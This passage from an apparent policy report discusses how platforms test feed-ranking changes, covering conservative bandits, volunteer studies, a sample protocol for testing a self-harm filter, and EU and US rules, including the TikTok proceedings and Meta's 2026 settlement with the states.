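A conservative bandit builds a limit on losses into the system itself. A bandit is an algorithm that learns which option is best while it is using them. A conservative one must stay close to what the old version would have achieved at every point:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} r_s \;\geq\; (1-\alpha) \sum_{s=1}^{t} r_s^{\text{old}} \quad \text{for every } t,$$

where $r_s$ is the expected result of view $s$ and $\alpha$ is the largest acceptable loss. Suppose the old ranking gets 0.10 clicks per view and $\alpha$ is 5%. At first the new ranking might get no clicks at all, so the algorithm can use it in at most 5% of views. Once the evidence shows that the new ranking gets at least 0.08, each use costs no more than 0.02, and the limit rises to 25% of views. When the figure reaches 0.095, the algorithm can use the new ranking freely.

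This guarantee holds with high probability and only for the quantity in the formula. A bandit that protects clicks could still let bullying double. The guarantee also covers only the total, so a small group of users could bear the whole loss. If the old version is itself harmful, as when a platform tests a new safeguard, staying close to it is the wrong goal.

### Studies with volunteers

Researchers can also test a feed on people who have agreed to take part. The largest such project ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, when academics and Meta staff changed the feeds of consenting users for about three months. One experiment gave chronological feeds to part of a sample of about 23,000 Facebook and 21,000 Instagram users. Another, with about 23,000 Facebook users, cut content from like-minded sources by about a third. Others removed reshared posts or political advertisements.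 *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as robust null effects on political attitudes, including polarisation.

During the study, Facebook also made emergency changes to its ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues argued that these changes had reduced misinformation in the control group's feed. The random assignment was still sound, but the control group wasn't getting Facebook's usual ranking. The earlier finding that a chronological feed raised views of untrustworthy content by 70% may therefore exaggerate how well the usual ranking limits such content. The original researchers defended their findings. Even when users volunteer for a study, it still depends on the company, which can change the control group's ranking while the test is running.

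Browser extensions at least partly remove researchers' dependence on the platform, because they rearrange a feed on the participant's own computer before it appears. Piccardi and colleagues used one for the experiment on hostile political posts that *Science* published in 2025. About 1,250 X users took part for ten days. A language model scored the posts, and the extension moved the hostile ones up for some people and down for others. Stray and colleagues put the change in feelings toward the opposing party at 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

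The Prosocial Ranking Challenge expanded the method to Facebook, Reddit and X, where the extension changed what participants saw for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray and colleagues invited other researchers to propose rankings that might reduce hostility between political groups, chose three of the proposals with the help of expert judges and added two of their own. One ranking promoted constructive posts, and a second also demoted hostile ones. A third added posts that challenge political stereotypes, a fourth added posts likely to appeal to both parties, and a fifth added news from credible sources. The analysis covers 9,386 American adults, including 2,729 in the control group.

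Taken together, the five rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

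The result on hostility is moderately convincing. The team preregistered ten main outcomes, and even if none had changed, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level, assuming the outcomes are independent. However, all five rankings moved hostility in the same direction, and the effect was similar in size to those in earlier experiments.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. The rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes accounted for most of this difference. A test designed to help people can make a service worse for them, which is a good reason to measure harm in every test. The rise in time spent on X doesn't show that its users preferred the new feeds, and because the survey combined all three platforms, it can't show whether X users in particular were worse off.

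Volunteer studies also have limits. The extension worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media on their phones. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, only 9,386 qualified for the analysis, and the last survey got 3,739 responses. Dropout rates were similar across arms, so these losses mainly limit how widely the results apply. About 7,000 people had a changed feed, so the study could easily miss a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000. The extension also recorded 196 million items from participants' feeds, and the people who wrote those posts hadn't agreed to take part.

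### A protocol for testing a safety feature

Suppose a video service with 100 million users has built a filter like the one discussed earlier, which breaks up clusters of videos about despair but may also hide videos about recovery. Its operators want to know whether the filter does more good than harm.

The service first applies the filter to stored feeds and counts how many clusters of sad videos it breaks up and how many videos about recovery it removes. It then uses test accounts that linger on sad videos to check whether the same videos return later in the day. If these checks leave little doubt that the filter helps, there is no longer equipoise, and the service should release the filter to everyone without a control group. Here, the filter removes many sad videos but also many about recovery, so the doubt remains.

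All minors get the filter immediately. So do adults who have recently searched for self-harm, reported a video about it, tried to reset their feed or already received a cluster of sad videos. These recorded actions won't identify everyone at risk, so the service asks the remaining adults to volunteer and tells them that a few, the control group, will get the filter four weeks later than the others. If anyone in the control group sees more than ten videos about despair in a day, the filter switches on for them at once. The service still counts them in the control group, which would otherwise lose its worst cases. This makes the filter look a little less effective than it is. The results apply mainly to adults at lower risk, because testing people at higher risk would mean withholding protection from those who need it most.

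The main measure of harm is a weekly survey question about whether the feed made people feel worse. Suppose 5% would say yes without the filter, and the service wants to detect a fall to 4%. With equal arms, it would need 16 × 0.0475/0.01² = 7,600 answers in each. But the arms don't need to be equal, because nearly everyone will get the filter anyway. If the treatment arm is ten times as large, about 4,200 answers from the control group are enough. If half of the participants reply, the test needs 8,400 people without the filter and 84,000 with it, so fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the service's users go without it for the test.

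With a control group of 8,400, the test can detect a change in viewing time only if it is larger than about 1.3 minutes a day. The protocol doesn't allow the service to enlarge or extend the test, even if it wants a more precise figure for its revenue forecasts.

To monitor serious harm, the service counts how many participants open its crisis-help page, and a reviewer outside the product team checks the count every day. The control group, which goes without the filter, is a tenth the size of the treatment group, so if the filter makes no difference, 1 case in 11 should come from the control group. If going without the filter doubles the risk, the share should be 1 in 6. The reviewer starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by (1/6)/(1/11) = 1.83 for each case in the control group and by (5/6)/(10/11) = 0.92 for each case in the treatment group. If the score reaches 5, the test stops and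 everyone gets the filter. For example, with 10 treatment cases and 4 control cases, the score is 4.7 and the test continues, but a fifth control case raises it to 8.7 and the test stops. The reviewer also runs the same calculation in the other direction to check whether the filter is doing harm, and can switch it off.

The test ends after 28 days whatever the results. The control group then gets the filter automatically, unless the evidence shows it is harmful. Four weeks may be too short to detect slow effects. If the service wants to continue, it has to ask the participants again and explain what it has learned so far.

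Before the test begins, the service files the plan, including the measures and the stopping rule, with the outside reviewer so nobody can quietly change it later. Within a month of the test ending, the service tells all participants which group they were in, what the filter did and whom to contact if they think the test harmed them. It also publishes the number of people in each group, every harm it counted and the effect on viewing time, even if the filter didn't work.

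## What does the law require, and who checks platforms' tests?

No European Union or US federal law requires a platform to use volunteers, a stopping rule or an outside reviewer when it tests a change to a social media feed. Most of the law concerns a platform's duty to assess and reduce the harm it does, which is different from a duty to disclose what its recommender optimises or to protect the people in its experiments.

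| Duty | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the target | Platforms must explain their main ranking parameters, but not the weights or the launch metric | No general federal duty |
| Assess and reduce harm | The largest platforms must do this every year and pay for an audit | Mostly state laws and legal settlements, and mostly for minors |
| Protect people in experiments | No specific rule for tests of social media feeds | Research rules that seldom reach a company's own tests |

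### European rules on ranking

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires all but small platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. The description must cover the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A platform could probably comply without disclosing its weights or launch metric, by writing that it considers which posts a user likes, replies to and watches because these show interest.

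Under Article 34, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks that their design creates, including risks to minors, elections and people's physical and mental well-being. They must do this at least once a year, and before introducing anything likely to have a critical impact on those risks. This wording covers a new feed more clearly than a change to a ranking weight. A platform that releases 50 small changes a year may reasonably regard none of them as critical, even though their effects add up. The annual assessment should detect the combined effect, but only if the platform measures the relevant harm.

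Article 35 requires these services to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. Its list of possible measures includes testing and adapting the recommender. So the Act treats tests as a way to reduce harm, but it doesn't set out a platform's duties to the people included in those tests.

The large services must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. That version can still be designed to increase engagement. For example, a feed that shows everyone in a country the day's most-shared videos ranks entirely by engagement without profiling anyone.

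Regulators can see much more than users can. The Commission can require a large platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender, so it can ask about launch metrics and holdouts. Each platform also pays for a yearly independent audit, although it may remove confidential information from the version it publishes. Researchers approved by a national regulator can apply for internal data that bears on the risks. The Commission's detailed rules, in force since October 2025, list A/B test results as an example of such data. But researchers can't easily request results from tests they don't know about, and a platform can object that sharing the data would expose trade secrets. Even public data has been hard to get, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to it.

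A separate law, the platform-to-business regulation of 2019, requires marketplaces, app stores and similar services to tell the businesses that sell through them the main parameters that determine their ranking, including whether payment can affect it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation in its Digital Omnibus package, arguing that newer laws cover most of the same requirements. The repeal takes effect only if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Sellers would still benefit from the Digital Services Act's rule on main parameters, except on small platforms, which are exempt.

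### The Commission's case against TikTok

The Commission is now testing how far the duty to reduce harm applies to what a recommender optimises. It opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, an analysis by the Norwegian law firm Schjødt. It has since issued three sets of preliminary findings about the service's design.

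The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), a press release from 6 February, reports the preliminary finding that TikTok hadn't adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender could harm users. The Commission also considered TikTok's time-management tools ineffective because people can easily dismiss them. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* lists changes the Commission thinks necessary, such as disabling infinite scroll, adding effective screen-time breaks and adapting the recommender. In July the Commission said that TikTok should stop recommending minors' videos to other users through the For You feed.

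The latest findings, issued on 6 November 2026, concern "rabbit holes", in which TikTok's feed responds to someone's interest in a subject by recommending more and more of it. The European Commission warns in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that this can harm people when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the Commission found failures under both Article 34 and Article 35, and that the findings have implications for other large platforms with similar feeds. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that, according to European officials, this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

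None of these findings is final, and TikTok can examine the evidence and respond. It called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The Commission can impose a fine of up to 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

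According to Martin, the Commission accepts that TikTok identified some of these risks in its own assessments but says the company failed to analyse them properly. A proper analysis would probably need to compare people who have a safeguard with people who don't, as TikTok's American holdout did. A strict duty to assess harm can therefore encourage companies to run the tests from which participants most need protection, unless the law also limits how companies run them.

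### American research rules and company tests

The main US rules for research on people, called the Common Rule, usually require informed consent and approval by an ethics board. But they cover only research that federal agencies conduct or support, and they define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A test that a platform funds itself to choose between two rankings will usually meet neither condition. Separate rules protect people in trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for the trial. University researchers usually answer to their own ethics boards, but a board may conclude that a company's experiment is outside its remit, as Cornell's did with the Facebook emotion study.

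Maryland extends the federal protections to all research on people in the state, whoever funds it. In 2014 the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that the Facebook and OkCupid experiments broke this law. Companies can reply that ordinary product tests don't aim to produce generalisable knowledge, but this is harder to argue once they have published the results in a scientific journal, as Facebook did.

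If the Common Rule were extended to every platform, some tests could still run without consent. A board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the research would otherwise be impracticable and the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, participants must also get more information afterwards. Meyer's conditions for testing without consent are similar. A comparison of two comment weights would probably qualify, but a test that withheld a promising safeguard from teenagers at risk probably wouldn't. The main change would be that somebody outside the product team decided whether a test needed consent before it began.

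The DETOUR Act, a bill introduced by Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer in 2019, would have created such a review for online services with more than 100 million users. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023, but Congress did not pass any of these versions. The 2019 bill would have banned companies from dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without each user's informed consent. An independent board would have had the power to approve, change or reject the research. Companies would also have had to report at least every 90 days on experiments meant to promote engagement or sales.

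The bill's definition of behavioural research included the study of observable actions, which would cover clicks. Read literally, the bill would have required consent for almost every A/B test. A company that runs 10,000 experiments a year would also have had to send its board about 40 every working day, and the board would have had to approve most of them in bulk. A more practical law could build on Felten's proposal that consent should depend on risk. Companies would register routine tests automatically, and the board would examine tests that deceive users, withhold a protection or involve topics such as self-harm.

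The EU's AI Act of 2024 restricts how companies test AI systems in real-world conditions before release, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Participants must generally give informed consent, and a test can last no more than six months, extendable once by another six. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to class the recommenders of the largest social media platforms as high-risk, but the final law left them out.

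Consumer protection law already applies to some experiments. American federal and state laws ban deceptive business practices, and a company can't excuse a false statement to customers by calling it a test. A placebo safety tool, like the one New York alleges, is therefore easier to challenge than a holdout. A company that quietly withholds a feature from some users may not have said anything false, unless it had announced that all users would get it.

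### Feeds for minors

Blackburn and Blumenthal, the senators who questioned TikTok about its holdout, are the main sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act. Their bill would require platforms to take reasonable care, when designing features, to prevent certain harms to minors, and to let minors opt out of personalised recommendations. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House didn't vote on it, and the sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025. In December 2025 a House subcommittee advanced a different version, which replaced the duty of care with a requirement to have reasonable policies against listed harms. Neither version had become law by the end of 2025.

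Some US states have gone further. A 2024 California law bars platforms from giving minors feeds personalised with their data unless a parent consents. New York passed a similar law the same year and left the detailed rules to its attorney general. Both laws change the default for minors, whereas the option in the Digital Services Act helps only people who find and choose it.

In November 2025, Meta sued to block California's restrictions (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2025). A federal appeals court had already ruled that a trade association couldn't bring this kind of challenge on companies' behalf, because it required individual companies to participate.

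Whether the First Amendment protects a feed depends partly on what the feed optimises. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that it protects a platform when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards, but left open whether it also protects a feed that responds only to how users behave. Most large feeds are between the two, because employees choose the weights and add rules about quality. A company that wants constitutional protection therefore has a reason to emphasise those choices, even if it tells the public that its feed simply reflects what people want.

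### What Meta agreed to do

A settlement can impose changes without resolving this question. On 26 August 2026, less than ten days into a trial in Oakland, California, Meta settled claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram in ways that harmed young people. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia took part. New Mexico and Florida were the only states that didn't. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

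Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, or about $18 billion including a separate agreement with Texas, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). About $5 billion of this depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. If they do, Meta will also extend its night-time block and tighten its daily limit. Meta (2026) argues that the protections can be truly effective only if its competitors adopt them too. That is plausible, since a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. However, Meta also has a commercial interest in its rivals facing the same limits.

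The settlement requires Meta to offer users under 18 a non-personalised, chronological feed. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that parents can make this feed the default. Otherwise the personalised feed remains the default. Meta also keeps control of its ranking weights and launch metrics, so the settlement requires less of Meta on ranking than California's law does.

Meta's settlement with states gives teenagers a default limit of two hours a day that only a parent can lift, according to ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). Meta must also restrict their access at night, mute notifications during school hours and show prompts that encourage breaks. CyberInsider reports that most of the settlement's requirements last ten years, but that the daily limit and night-time block initially last five.

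A time limit reduces the harm that a recommender's target can cause, but it doesn't change the target. Suppose teenagers are limited to 120 minutes a day, and a new version of the recommender makes people want to use the app for 10% longer. A teenager who used it for 60 minutes a day now uses it for 66, one who used it for 115 stops at 120, and one already at the limit stays there. Average use still rises, so if the launch metric is time spent, the new version scores better than the old one.

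Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on an independent auditor, who will have access to staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. Bansal and Hendrix say the auditor can report concerns directly to the states. Meta must produce a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are non-binding. The auditor checks whether Meta carries out the agreed terms, which is narrower than checking whether its recommender harms people. According to EPIC, the audits last five years, so they may end halfway through the longer commitments. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, says the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data.

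**Experiments.** The settlement's main published terms include no rules on A/B tests, such as requiring consent or limiting control groups, but they should still affect tests indirectly. If Meta has promised the daily limit to all teenagers, it can hardly withhold it from a tenth of them to measure its effect. CyberInsider also reports that the settlement bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features, which would probably rule out testing a placebo version of one. But neither term would stop Meta from withholding a new safeguard that it had invented itself and not yet promised to anyone.

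The settlement also creates an independent research foundation, and Meta says it will supply data from consenting users for studies of teenagers' well-being. These studies could produce useful evidence, but without random assignment they wouldn't show what the feed caused.

The California Attorney General emphasises the auditor's extensive access and the new protections. EPIC calls the commitments an improvement but says most follow obligations that a growing number of states already impose. Others object that the settlement does not restrict infinite scroll, or that it relies too much on parents. Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that some observers think the states obtained concessions that a court would have found unconstitutional if a law had imposed them.

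TikTok settled a similar case with Alabama in September 2026 and agreed to pay up to $300 million. Claims Journal reports the sum but does not mention any changes to TikTok's feed or experiments. Other states' cases, including New York's, were still pending in October.

### Project Mercury

Even an auditor with wide access may struggle to assess research that a company has abandoned. In 2020 Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study in which people temporarily stopped using Meta's services. In November 2025 Reuters reported on court filings about the study by US school districts suing Meta. According to the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The districts allege that Meta then called off further work instead of publishing the findings.

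Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the company ended the study because its method was flawed. He argued that the study had found only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. The filings quote a Meta researcher who thought the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

Stone is right that people know when they have stopped using Facebook, so those who expect to feel better may report that they do. But every study of this kind has the same problem, and it is a better reason to design a follow-up than to stop. Academics working with Meta did carry out a larger study around the 2020 election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) found that six weeks away improved people's emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.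 Expectations could have contributed to these effects too. These findings make Mercury's reported result more plausible, but they also suggest that the average effect is small.

Critics can condemn a study for not telling participants what is happening, but if it does tell them, the company can dismiss it. Blind testing with consent, as in drug trials, would largely solve both problems.

It wouldn't prevent the company from stopping the study or keeping the results to itself. Medicine deals with this partly by requiring many clinical trials to be listed on a public register, so others can notice when a trial produces no published results. A similar register of platform experiments would have revealed Project Mercury five years before a lawsuit did. An auditor could also use it to ask about studies that ended early.

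### Publishing launch metrics and holdout results

In their 2025 report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Moehring and colleagues ask platforms to publish the metrics by which they judge product teams, run long-term holdouts, and publish the aggregated results. Users could then learn the combined effect of a year's changes to the service. In an invented example, a platform might report that people who received all of the past year's changes spent 4% more time in the app than the holdout group, but that 6% more of them regretted that time.

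This proposal needs an exception for safety features. Otherwise, people held out from every change for a year would also miss every new protection. A platform could give those protections to everyone and still measure the combined effect of its other changes.

Companies might object that the results are trade secrets. This concern is reasonable for the effect of a single feature, because competitors could copy whatever worked. It is weaker for a yearly total that combines hundreds of changes, and weaker still for the name of a launch metric, because competitors gain little from learning that a platform values retention.

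Gaming is also a bigger problem for weights than for launch metrics. If creators learn that copying a link has a large weight, they can ask viewers to copy links, but a single creator can do little to change a platform's six-month retention. The platform's staff could game launch metrics more easily, by choosing a flattering measure or rewording a survey until the answers improve. Setting the questions in advance and having an auditor check the calculations would make this harder.

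Averages over large groups raise fewer privacy concerns than the individual records that outside researchers sometimes need. A platform can leave out results for very small groups and let approved researchers analyse sensitive records on a secure system without copying them.

Disclosure may discourage companies from measuring harm at all, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Meta paid for Project Mercury, which ended up as evidence in a lawsuit against the company, and a cautious lawyer might conclude that Meta should never have run the study. If a law required platforms to publish only the harms they had measured, the platform that measured the least would look the safest. The law would therefore also have to require every large platform to measure harm, using the same core questions.
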